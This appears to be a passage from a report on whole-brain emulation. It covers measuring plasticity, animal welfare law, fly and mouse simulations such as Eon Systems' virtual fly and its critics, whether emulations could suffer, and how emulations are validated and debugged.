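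This approach is attractive because researchers would need to measure the components of a brain but not every circuit built from them. If it worked, the 700-fold gap in mouse recordings would matter much less. The fly model of Minnick and colleagues is encouraging because it did so much without fitting, but most of its failures came from missing information, such as electrical connections and background activity. The fly is also an unusually favourable case, since decades of experiments have established what many of its individual neurons do.

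### Measuring how neurons change

A neuron's response to an input takes milliseconds, so researchers can observe it thousands of times in one session. Plasticity takes longer. Some synapses become stronger or weaker for a few seconds after a burst of activity. The changes that support lasting memories develop over minutes to hours, and neurons gain and lose synapses over days to weeks.

To work out the rules, researchers would ideally follow particular synapses in an intact brain for days while recording the signals that reach them. Current methods cannot do this in enough detail. The microscopes that reveal a synapse's fine structure and molecules need fixed tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Prolonged live imaging causes damage, and even a worm typically tolerates only a few hours in total, in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes.

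Researchers could instead grow many similar neurons in dishes and stop each one at a different time. They would grow the neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known chemical environment, fix them and examine their molecules. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time. A rough 2026 estimate, made with help from an AI model, gives these totals for a programme lasting about a year:

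| Number of measurements | Microscopes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of what its neighbours are doing. If the rules depend heavily on context, the number could reach 100 million or more. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and more funding can't speed this up much, so every new round of experiments would add months. Neurons in a dish may also change differently from neurons in a brain, which would require further work on animals.

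A model of plasticity can fail because of errors elsewhere in the network. Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated fly a learning rule that weakened certain synapses when dopamine was present, and training made it avoid an odour it had approached before. But in the original network, where most Kenyon cells responded to everything, training on one odour weakened the response to a second odour just as much. Learning became specific to the trained odour only after the researchers corrected the overactive synapses.

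### Animals already have their own rules

Recording from a living brain can harm the animal, because researchers may operate on its skull, insert electrodes or hold its head still. Animal research law governs these harms, as it does those of scanning, and a rule protecting emulations would give the animal no further protection.

In the EU, Directive 2010/63/EU covers live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and mammal foetuses in the last third of development. Its recitals cite scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain and distress. The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* also protects living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods. According to Newcastle University, the Act protects fish once they can feed independently, and it applies to procedures that may cause at least as much pain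 or distress as a skilfully given injection.

US coverage is less uniform. The Animal Welfare Act excludes cold-blooded animals and the rats, mice and birds bred for research. The Public Health Service's policy covers all live vertebrates, but only in research that the service conducts or funds, including through NIH grants. A privately funded mouse project could therefore fall outside both.

| | Worms and fruit flies | Zebrafish larvae | Laboratory mice |
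|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | No | Once they feed independently | Yes |
| UK act | No | Once they feed independently | Yes |
| US Animal Welfare Act | No | No | No |
| US Public Health Service policy | No | Yes, if the service funds the work | Yes, if the service funds the work |

None of these rules protect the two smallest animals that researchers are trying to emulate. For the others, EU authorities must evaluate and decide on a project within 40 working days of receiving a complete and correct application. These eight weeks are short compared with the time it takes to develop a recording method. The authorities can extend the deadline once, by up to 15 working days, if a project is complex or multidisciplinary. An authorisation can last up to five years.

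### Where a part-model becomes a whole brain

Researchers do most of their fitting with part-models, which are running models of a neuron, circuit or brain region. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes one that covers a core set of the neurons that control whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. The model's developers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured in real worms. The largest mouse models that Schons mentions also cover only regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons.

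A model of one neuron reproduces only what that cell does, and few people think that a single cell in a dish can suffer. A model of part of the visual cortex lacks signals from the body and nearly everything that lets an animal want to escape something. This is a good reason to treat partial models much more leniently than models of whole brains, though it is not conclusive, since nobody knows how much of a brain is necessary for consciousness.

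Size is a poor basis for deciding which models to treat leniently. The mouse column has more than 160 times as many neurons as an entire worm. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. That is reasonable for comparing research, but as a legal threshold it would let a team run 89% of a mouse brain without restriction. The function of the included regions probably matters more than size, and a small model of the circuits involved in pain might deserve more caution than a much larger model of the cerebellum.

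Researchers also use whole-brain models to study single pathways. When Minnick and colleagues gave their network a brief pulse of odour, only 6,775 of its 172,433 neurons (about 4%) fired. A rule that covered every simulation of a whole brain running as one system would include this test, even though its purpose was to check a few circuits. The same network later controlled a simulated body and learned to avoid an odour, which is much closer to what a welfare rule would be meant to address.

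The boundary matters most when a team wants to adjust all of a model's parameters together, because the team must then run the whole brain model many times, possibly thousands, before anyone considers it finished. The team could avoid many of these runs by fitting one region at a time and replaying recorded activity in place of the rest of the brain. In a mouse, however, researchers can record only about one neuron in 70 at once, so they would have to invent most of that activity.

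Parts that work separately may also go wrong when combined. In the fly model, silencing three types of neuron in the smell pathway together reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to 25%, whereas adding up their separate effects predicted 46%. A model of the smell pathway alone could have revealed this interaction, but an interaction between distant regions might appear only in an integrated run. A ban on integrated runs would therefore allow most fitting but could stop a team from finishing it.

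## Running a whole emulated brain

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a fly or human brain. None was an accurate emulation, and probably none of them felt anything. But they show what happens when all the parts of a model run together, and what researchers would have to add before there was any welfare for a rule to protect.

### One cycle of a run

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, presented a virtual fly in March 2026 in which a brain model and a simulated body form a closed loop. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the software synchronises the two every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Suppose the fly's front leg touches sugar. One cycle then goes like this:

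1. Software activates the neurons that respond to sugar on a real fly's leg.
2. The brain model updates its roughly 140,000 neurons. Spikes from the taste neurons raise or lower the voltage of the neurons they connect to, and some of those fire in turn.
3. Software reads a handful of output neurons. Some set the walking speed or the direction, and one, called MN9, extends the proboscis, which the fly eats with.
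4. Controllers in the body model turn these readings into movements of the fly's joints, and a physics engine calculates where the body ends up.
5. The new position changes what the fly touches and tastes, which sets the input for the next cycle.

The brain model is older than the virtual fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage leaks back to rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Each neuron's total input, *g*, fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

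dg/dt = −g / τ

When a neuron fires, its signal reaches the receiving neuron 1.8 milliseconds later. For every synapse between the two, the signal raises the receiving neuron's *g* by 0.275 millivolts if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. Neurons rest at −52 millivolts and fire at −45. Because *g* decays faster than the voltage responds to it, a resting neuron needs signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire. After firing, it resets and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

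A signal can therefore cross at most eight connections in one 15-millisecond cycle. Eon Systems acknowledges that exchanging information with the body only once per cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

### What a run adds to a map or a part-model

When a whole emulated brain runs, its regions supply one another's input, whereas a stored map is static and a model of one part lacks real signals from the rest of the brain. Activity can circulate between the regions, and what the model does can depend on what it did a moment earlier. If the model is connected to a body, its actions also affect what happens to it next. Running the regions together matters for welfare because pain and fear in animals involve perception, bodily state, memory and action together, and only a whole-brain run could include all of them.

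However, most of a model can stay silent even when all of it is running, as in the brief odour test by Minnick and colleagues. Neurons in the model of Shiu and colleagues don't fire until someone stimulates them. A weak sugar signal activated 45 of its 127,400 neurons. The strongest activated 455, or about 0.4%, so the run was hardly different from a stored map for the other 99.6%.

### What researchers have run so far

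The fly models are small enough to run on ordinary computers, but two other simulations needed supercomputers. Schons describes how Fudan University in China simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. GeekWire reported that a Japanese team and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, simulated a mouse's cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer.

| Run | What ran | Simulated time and speed | What was missing |
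|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 simple neurons with mapped wiring | 30 runs of one second per experiment, each about 300 times slower than real time on one processor thread | Body, plasticity, neuropeptides, electrical connections, background activity |
| Embodied fly, March 2026 (Eon Systems) | The same kind of brain model, a separate vision model and a body | 15-millisecond cycles, repeated for the length of a video | Nerve cord, plasticity, hormones, most senses |
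| Public fly demonstrations, September 2026 (Mineault) | Networks based on the male fly map, often with extra trained software | Varied | In most cases, a full loop from sensation to movement |
| Human-scale network, 2024 (Schons) | 86 billion neurons with estimated wiring | About five minutes, 120 times slower than real time | A real connectome and most of the synapses |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 (GeekWire) | Nearly 10 million detailed neurons | Up to 32 times slower than real time | The rest of the brain, plasticity, neuromodulators, detailed sensory input |

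Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. Many of the predictions were fairly easy. In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101, but only 14 types had this effect in real flies, so a model that always predicted no response would have been right about 92. On the predictions outside this test, the model's accuracy was 84%. A different test gives better evidence that the wiring matters. With the real connection strengths, a sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the strengths, it did so in only one of 100.

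Eon's chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg 2026), announcing that the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining how this was measured. The figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues. If so, it describes how well a brain model without a body predicted the responses of particular neurons and the proboscis, not how often Eon's fly behaves like a real one.

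The body also produced much of the behaviour in Eon's video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay published about two weeks after the video, explains that the brain model only selected among a few behaviours. Ready-made controllers for walking and grooming then generated the movements, replacing the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses. The essay argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals could look like fly behaviour in such a body. It adds that the glowing neurons shown beside the fly came from the separate vision model, which by Eon's own account had little influence on what the fly did.

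Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, and even weaker evidence that it feels anything. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled not by a mapped brain but by an artificial neural network trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

The male fly map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now include it too, but most of the September demonstrations made little use of the opportunity. Mineault reports that the simulated fly playing the video game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track, barely used its visual input and could not play other tracks. Some developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and others adjusted the connectome itself until the network could do the task, so the training rather than the fly's wiring may explain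 the results. The fly model by Minnick and colleagues, which found odours and learned to avoid one, comes much closer to a real closed-loop run.

The Fudan network had as many neurons as a human brain, but its developers only estimated the wiring, using an MRI scan of one researcher's brain at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. At 1/120 of real speed, the five simulated minutes would have taken about ten hours. If a run like this involved experience, running it slowly would probably not reduce the harm, because the model would go through the same sequence of states.

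The mouse run had far more biological detail. Each neuron consisted of hundreds of compartments, and the model calculated the flow of ions in each. But it covered only the cortex, which has about a seventh of a mouse's neurons. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that Fugaku could probably also run a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but warned that being able to run a model does not make it complete or accurate. Laboratories may therefore run networks as large as a monkey's brain long before they have the data to emulate one.

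### Sandberg's principle

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with the real one. This has become known as the principle of assuming the most, which means treating an emulation as if it could have all the mental properties of the original unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse also counts as cruel.

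The reason for the principle is that an emulation has, in Sandberg's words, "essentially the same" internal causal structure as the original brain (quoted in *Can software suffer?*, 2014). In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach because he does not expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it.

The principle works best for accurate emulations. It would give Eon's fly the benefit of the doubt, but only up to the level of a real fly. Its implications for the Fudan network are less clear. Taken literally, the principle would give the network the same care as a person, because the original is a human. But the network's wiring was mostly guesswork, and it would be odd to treat it as a person just because it has 86 billion neurons. Sandberg doesn't seem to intend this. According to Live Science,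 Sandberg once turned off a computer, realised that this also deleted a neural network and wondered whether that counted as killing something, but decided not to worry because the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria people step on every day.

An inaccurate model could still suffer, though. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who worries that the first conscious machines would have serious mental deficits and experience them. He compares building such machines to engineering infants with cognitive disabilities for research. A faulty mouse emulation might therefore suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does. This is a reason not to rule out suffering in a model merely because it fails some tests, but it doesn't show that a network with invented wiring experiences anything.

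### Could the fly models feel anything?

Andregg calls Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal". According to the announcement, nobody knows what the fly experiences, but Eon takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something and wants to give it a rich environment.

This caution fits Sandberg's principle, but the description of the fly does not match Eon's technical account. Eon acknowledges that the fly largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. A richer environment would also make little difference to this fly, because its vision hardly affects its behaviour and it can't form long-term memories. It might matter to a later model that had these abilities.

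Andregg defends the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that every model with some real wiring would then be a partial upload, including the one Shiu and colleagues published two years earlier. Levels could still be useful for deciding which models need protection, but they would have to reflect features that matter to feeling, such as internal states, not just how much of the wiring a model includes.

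Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious, which is probably right, though nobody has a test that could prove it. The evidence supports this view for the September demonstrations, many of which depended on software unrelated to a fly's brain. But an incomplete loop between the senses and the body can't rule out experience by itself, since people dream vividly while nearly motionless and with little sensory input. The model by Minnick and colleagues also did complete the loop. A better reason to doubt that current fly models feel anything is that they lack most of the internal changes that make a real fly hungry, aroused or alarmed.

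The disagreement also depends on what a mind is. Many philosophers think a mind requires the right internal organisation, which an emulation tries to copy. If only inputs and outputs mattered, Eon's fly would have the same mind with the three-rule script in place of its brain model, and few people would accept that such a script can suffer.

### From worms to humans

The chance that a run involves suffering like the original animal's is roughly the product of three probabilities:

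- that the original animal can suffer;
- that the model reproduces whatever makes this possible;
- that a digital computer can have experiences at all.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that flies can suffer, a 1% chance that a current fly model reproduces the relevant processes and an 80% chance that a computer running those processes would have experiences. The overall chance that the model can suffer is then 0.24%. For a well-tested mouse emulation, the same three figures might be 95%, 80% and 80%, which gives 61%. People who agree on the chance that a computer would have experiences might therefore treat running the fly model and the mouse emulation very differently.

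The species mostly affects the first probability. A worm has 302 neurons and may not be able to suffer, so even a perfect emulation of one might not be able to either. The case that flies can suffer is stronger. Schons points out that they learn, remember, court one another with songs and differ in personality, though none of this proves that they have feelings. The question will probably first become practical for flies and fish, because the Allen Institute reports estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could be three to eight years away.

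There is much less doubt that mice can feel pain, and laws in many places already assume they can. The remaining doubts are mostly about whether a model of their brain running on a computer could feel it too. There is no doubt that humans feel pain, but the Allen Institute puts human emulation a few decades away, so there is more time to prepare for it.

A human emulation could also answer questions. Sandberg told Live Science that asking one whether it is conscious and in pain would start to provide "philosophically relevant information". The answer would need careful interpretation, because a language model trained on human writing can also say that it is in pain. An emulation's answer would be better evidence if its neural activity produced the words in the same way as the original person's brain would, which researchers would have to establish by validating the model. They would also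 have to run the emulation before they could question it, so they would risk causing pain before they had this evidence about whether it could feel any.

### Missing plasticity, body or chemistry

Some missing parts affect the second probability more than others. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale from pure simulation to emulation. A model at the emulation end has the components on Schons's list and covers nearly all the neurons in the body, including those outside the brain.

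A model's lack of plasticity is a weak reason to dismiss the possibility that it feels pain. Some people with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories but still feel pain. If a model with fixed connections could suffer, it could presumably suffer from moment to moment. But it couldn't learn to dread a particular experiment or develop a lasting trauma, so the total harm might be smaller.

The lack of a body could reduce or increase the risk. Without one, a model receives no signals from injuries, the usual cause of pain. But researchers can activate any neuron directly, as Shiu and colleagues did with the neurons that respond to bitter tastes. Gizmodo argues that an emulated brain could not function properly without a body and surroundings. Waking up without either might resemble extreme sensory deprivation for an accurate human emulation. This is much less of a worry for the Fudan network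 and the mouse cortex, because neither was an accurate copy of a brain that had relied on a body.

The best reason to doubt that present models suffer is that they are missing some of the brain's chemistry. Eon Systems notes that a real fly's response to the same stimulus depends on hunger, arousal, mating state and recent experience. Many of these differences are caused by hormones and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. In mammals, these chemicals are also closely involved in fear and distress. A model without anything like hunger is unlikely to suffer from hunger, even if its body walks realistically towards food.

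Researchers want to add all these features because a model will not match a real animal without them. As the models become more accurate, researchers will have fewer reasons to assume that running them is harmless.

### If digital computers cannot be conscious

The philosopher John Searle holds that minds depend on particular causal powers of biological brains, which a program does not acquire by imitating them. On this view, even a perfect model of a brain would not feel pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

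*Everything and More*, by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, suggests that consciousness needs neurons' conversions between electrical and chemical signals. If this means that consciousness depends on the pattern of these conversions, modellers could try to include them, though they might need much finer detail than most plans for emulation assume. If it means that consciousness depends on the actual chemicals, extra detail would not help. The mouse cortex model calculated the flow of ions in billions of compartments, but it contained only numbers representing those ions, as would a more detailed model.

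*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* presents the main objection. Aaronson complains that Searle never explains what the brain's special powers are. If an emulation behaves exactly as a person does, denying that it has a mind because of what it is made of looks like a "meatist" double standard. Aaronson does consider one physical difference that might matter. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if a brain's behaviour depended on such states, there would be limits on how well anyone could copy or predict it. A digital program has no such limits. This idea is speculative, and the runs so far provide no evidence either way, because none came close to copying an individual brain.

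*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it was that computers could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. Participants cited brain emulation as one reason to think this possible, and a possible need for biological material as a reason for doubt. The survey is some evidence against sceptics who think computers can never be conscious, but it doesn't show whether Eon's fly feels anything, because it asked only about what is possible in principle.

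If the sceptics are right, no step in brain emulation poses a welfare risk to the emulation, not even running an accurate copy of a human brain in conditions that would be agony for a person. Any delay from a welfare rule would then protect no one. It might even harm living animals, because laboratories would keep experimenting for longer on mice that accurate emulations could replace.

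## Validating and debugging an emulation

Once a whole-brain model runs, researchers have to check whether it matches the original animal, correct it where it doesn't, and run it again. A limit on integrated runs would affect this work more than any earlier step. The size of the effect depends on which tests need the whole brain and how long each one has to run.

The table gives rough times for one trial of each test. The last column assumes the model runs at 1/120 of real speed, as the Fudan network does.

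| Test | Is a part-model enough? | Simulated time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict unseen neural activity | For one region, if recordings supply its input | 30 seconds | 1 hour |
| Respond correctly to stimulation or damage | For a single pathway | 3 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Behave correctly in a body | For a simple reflex | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Learn over days | For the learning rule at one type of synapse | 1 week | 840 days |

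### Predicting unseen neural activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned the larval zebrafish recording into a public benchmark for this test. During the two-hour recording, the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either 4 or 256 consecutive images of the brain's activity, taken about 0.9 seconds apart, and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

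Most models did better than a baseline that assumed each neuron would stay at its recent average. A baseline that repeated each neuron's usual response to the same display was harder to beat. When models received only four images, 53 of 120 runs did better than this second baseline at the end of the half-minute.

Later gains on the easiest version of the task, predicting a single image ahead, have been small. According to *Aster* (2026), the best model designed by people has an error of 0.0182. The AI system presented in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) wrote one with an error of 0.0176, 3% lower. Nobody knows how much further the error can fall, because some brain activity is random or depends on things the researchers did not record, such as smells. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also tests how well models infer the activity of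 hidden neurons from the others. When all its test data was recorded after the training data, the tasks were so hard that good and bad models scored almost the same.

None of these forecasting models is an emulation, and a good score does not show that a model works like the brain. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated zebrafish whose 36-unit visual circuit was fully known. An AI system searched for programs that predicted the circuit's activity. The best program was nearly perfect for the kinds of motion in its training data but did badly on a new kind, and it relied on connections that did not exist. The researchers then gave the system the real connections but not their strengths. The best program from this second search found the correct signs and relative strengths, and its connection error was more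 than 30 times smaller than the first program's.

This is encouraging for emulation, which starts from a connectome. But the same experiment showed that a correct model can fail the test. Without the fish's visual input, the true circuit's activity died away, and its predictions were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Researchers therefore need to record what the animal sensed as well as what its neurons did.

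### Stimulating and damaging the model

Researchers can also stimulate or remove particular neurons in a model and compare the result with experiments on real animals. Zanichelli and colleagues call for more of these tests because models with different internal connections can predict ordinary activity equally well.

Minnick and colleagues set the pass mark for each pathway in their fly model before testing it. They also repeated every test on a shuffled network in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. A pathway passed only if the signal got through the real wiring but not the shuffled version. In some tests, the stimulation lasted just two or three seconds.

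Researchers tested the effects of damage on a simulated fly by removing its mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells. The simulated fly still walked normally, but in 20 runs it never reached any of three odour sources. When they instead removed the same number of neurons at random, it reached 2.55 of the three on average. To validate the model, researchers would have to compare these results with those from real flies with the same damage.

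A partial model is enough to test one pathway, such as the one from the neurons that detect an approaching object to the neuron that triggers an escape jump. But testing a pathway in isolation can mislead. One steering neuron, DNa01, turned the simulated fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent, but the right way once the smell receptors supplied some background activity.

These tests are short, but some could be among the most harmful. For example, checking that an emulated mouse's pain pathways work requires activating them.

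### Behaving correctly in a body

*The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint, shows that a convincing performance in a simulated body can prove little. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted it about two weeks after Eon announced its virtual fly. They connected a network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They put an artificial neural network between the worm network's motor neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by rewarding movements that resembled a real fly's. The combined system learned to walk while the worm network's parameters stayed fixed.

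Benjamin Cowley, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, explained in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough that deep learning can turn it into leg movements. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

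In the preprint, Brunton's team did not test a random network, a control that reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked for. One reviewer also pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's wiring. The experiment shows that a body can walk like a fly without a fly's brain, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the worm's wiring.

The model by Minnick and colleagues had no trained software between brain and body, but its behaviour could still hide serious errors. A hand-written rule chose which way the fly turned, using the difference in smell between its left and right sides and a number from the brain model representing how attractive the smell was. When the researchers removed the mushroom body but fixed that number near its normal value, the fly reached all three odour sources in every run. The missing brain region would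 not have shown up in a test of behaviour, but a comparison of neural activity would have revealed it immediately.

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that researchers should score an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches the original's, not by how efficiently it completes a task. For a fly, they could check whether the neurons that track its heading behave as they do in a real fly, including when it is not performing a task.

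Shuffling the wiring also helps show whether it matters, but the result can depend on how researchers set the parameters they haven't measured. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared real and shuffled wiring in models of three fly circuits. In a model of smell learning, one set of real connections improved memory accuracy by 0.09 when Liu tuned each version separately, but lowered it by the same amount when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with independent data. At the parameter value that imaging suggests is most realistic, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, so some other part of the model must be wrong. In the heading circuit, by contrast, only the real wiring kept a stable heading signal, whichever way Liu tuned the models.

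Minnick and colleagues used the same parameters for their real and shuffled networks. Earlier modellers had chosen one of these, the strength of each synapse, to make a feeding pathway work with real wiring. The large gap between the two networks may therefore exaggerate how much the wiring contributes.

A model of part of the brain can control a body in a simple reflex. For example, the 36-unit zebrafish circuit makes a simulated fish swim and turn with moving stripes. Behaviour that combines several senses, internal states and memory requires running the parts together, usually for seconds or minutes.

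### Learning over days

An accurate emulation would also have to learn and remember as the original does. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by how long they can keep learning, from seconds to years. The fly model that learned to avoid an odour needed only one of the six training episodes its developers gave it, so it provides little evidence about learning over days.

A part-model can show whether a synapse becomes stronger or weaker when it should, but not whether an animal learns the right things, because this depends on what the animal senses and does. There is no obvious way to shorten the test. If a memory takes three days to settle in the original brain, researchers have to simulate three days to see whether it settles in the emulation. A short run would also miss slow faults, such as connections that strengthen a little every day until the network becomes unstable.

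Behaviour can also be misleading here. In one control experiment, Minnick and colleagues gave flies the punishment signal without the odour. None of the 20 flies approached the odour afterwards, as if they had learned to associate the two. The cause was a fault in the smell pathway, which was active whether or not the odour was present.

### A proposed set of tests for human emulations

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose combining two groups of tests. One examines how often the network's neurons fire, how regular the intervals between spikes are, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to stimuli. The other uses established psychological tests, in which an emulated person might solve mazes, recognise a figure after a delay, name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or recall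 personal memories.

An emulation's test results should match the original person's, even where those were poor. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers would have to give the person all the tests beforehand. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing the emulation soon after it first runs, because becoming an emulation could itself change someone's personality and goals.

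Linssen and Koene's proposal is a starting point. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores are good enough, and that passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. Many of the psychological tests require language, so they would not work for mice. Almost all of them need an integrated run, and an hour of testing would take five days at 1/120 of real speed.

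### One debugging cycle

The overactive smell pathway in the fly model, where 68% of Kenyon cells responded to an odour, shows what happens after a test fails.

Minnick and colleagues first checked whether the odour was causing the activity. When the network started from complete silence, the Kenyon cells stayed silent. A small amount of input switched them on, and 67% kept firing after the input stopped. This pointed to a loop in which neurons kept exciting one another.

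To find the loop, the researchers silenced 11 types of excitatory neuron one at a time. Silencing one type, which has only 34 cells, reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to 50%. Silencing any of the other types alone made little difference, but silencing all 11 together reduced the share to 3%.

The model probably exaggerated the effect of these neurons. In real flies, they excite their neighbours largely through electrical connections. The model lacks those connections, but it treated all the neurons' chemical synapses as fully excitatory. The researchers set a target of 3–15% active Kenyon cells and tried eight strengths for these synapses. Reducing the synapses to 15% of their original strength met the target. The model was also known to have the wrong transmitter for the APL neuron, but correcting that error helped less and left too many Kenyon cells active.

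Then they repeated the learning experiment. This time, flies that had received the punishment signal alone still approached the odour, while flies that had received both together avoided it.

But the correction only partly worked. When the model was in its body and an odour activated all its smell receptors, 68% of the Kenyon cells still fired, compared with 77% before the change. The researchers also chose the new strength because it gave the right result, and nobody had measured it in a fly. Another round of debugging might replace it with electrical connections, and they would then need to repeat the earlier tests in case the change broke something else.

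### Whether faults could be unpleasant

Nobody has an emulation accurate enough to show whether faults like these would feel like anything. The best available clues come from people and are hard to interpret.

Runaway activity resembles a seizure. Some seizures cause intense fear and others cause loss of consciousness, so runaway activity in a human emulation might be terrifying, or it might prevent any experience at all.

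Errors in chemical signalling could be harder to notice. In a mammal's pain pathways, a sign error like the APL neuron's could make a signal that normally dulls pain increase it instead, or it could abolish pain. Either could happen while the brain's overall activity looked normal.

Missing sensation clearly affects behaviour. When Minnick and colleagues removed the signals that warn of approaching objects, the simulated fly walked into a wall and stayed there. But an emulation with missing senses does not necessarily feel less. People who have lost a limb often feel pain where it used to be.

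Linssen and Koene think crude emulations of people might be prone to mental disorders, including ones that do not occur in nature. They also note that synapses missed during mapping could erase or distort memories. Both possibilities are plausible, but they are not findings.

Researchers could reduce the risk from some faults without knowing how those faults would feel to the emulation. For example, software could stop a run when too many neurons fired at once. At 1/120 of real speed, one simulated second takes two minutes, so there would usually be time to intervene. Restarting from a state saved before the fault would remove any memory of it, but would not undo any suffering it had caused.

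### Doing with fewer integrated runs

Researchers could do much of the debugging on models of only part of the brain. The fly's smell pathway, from its receptors to the Kenyon cells, has about 8,600 neurons, or 5% of the network. Researchers could have found the loop and tried different synapse strengths with those neurons alone. They could not have established how the correction affected navigation or learned behaviour.

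Small tests can check the computer as well. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, inserted a small network into the Fudan simulation and ran the same network separately on ordinary processors. The spikes matched exactly, which showed that the larger machine was doing the calculations correctly. The test did not check whether those calculations described a human brain.

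Short runs are enough for most tests of stimulation and for predictions of the next half-minute, but they cannot show whether the model remains stable or forms lasting memories. Numerical errors can also build up over time. When Lu and colleagues compared one-millisecond steps with much finer ones, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% over one simulated second, and the difference tended to grow in longer runs. Using short runs may not reduce the total simulated time, because a thousand half-minute runs add up to more than eight hours.

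Saved logs let many researchers study the same run without repeating it. If a team stores the activity of every neuron, others can later check firing patterns that the team didn't think to examine. But researchers cannot tell from a log how the model would have responded to different inputs. Minnick and colleagues showed this by turning the fly's starting position by 30 degrees and replaying the leg commands from successful runs. The fly reached 2% of the odour sources with the replayed commands, compared with 94% when the brain model ran and could respond to the fly's new position.

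Researchers can test their methods on artificial circuits before applying them to a brain. Because they know the true wiring, they can check whether a method finds it. Liu used artificial data to check ways of comparing real and shuffled wiring. In one case, the usual method favoured the real wiring even though that wiring's true overall effect was slightly harmful. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they can't show that a particular emulation is accurate. The artificial zebrafish circuit had 36 units, and its developers could observe all of them without noise, but no one can observe a mammal's brain so completely.

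### How slow computers limit long tests

At 1/120 of real speed, a five-minute test takes ten hours, so a team could run it overnight. One simulated week takes 840 days, or about two years and four months. If a fault appeared after five simulated days, the team would have waited 600 days to see it, and might have to wait another 600 to learn whether a correction worked.

The speed depends on how active the network is. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds of computing for each simulated second when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. At the faster speed, simulating a week would take 455 days. Researchers could not have tested the Fudan network for learning anyway, because its connections did not change with experience. The detailed mouse cortex simulation ran up to 32 times slower than real time, so simulating a week could take 224 days.

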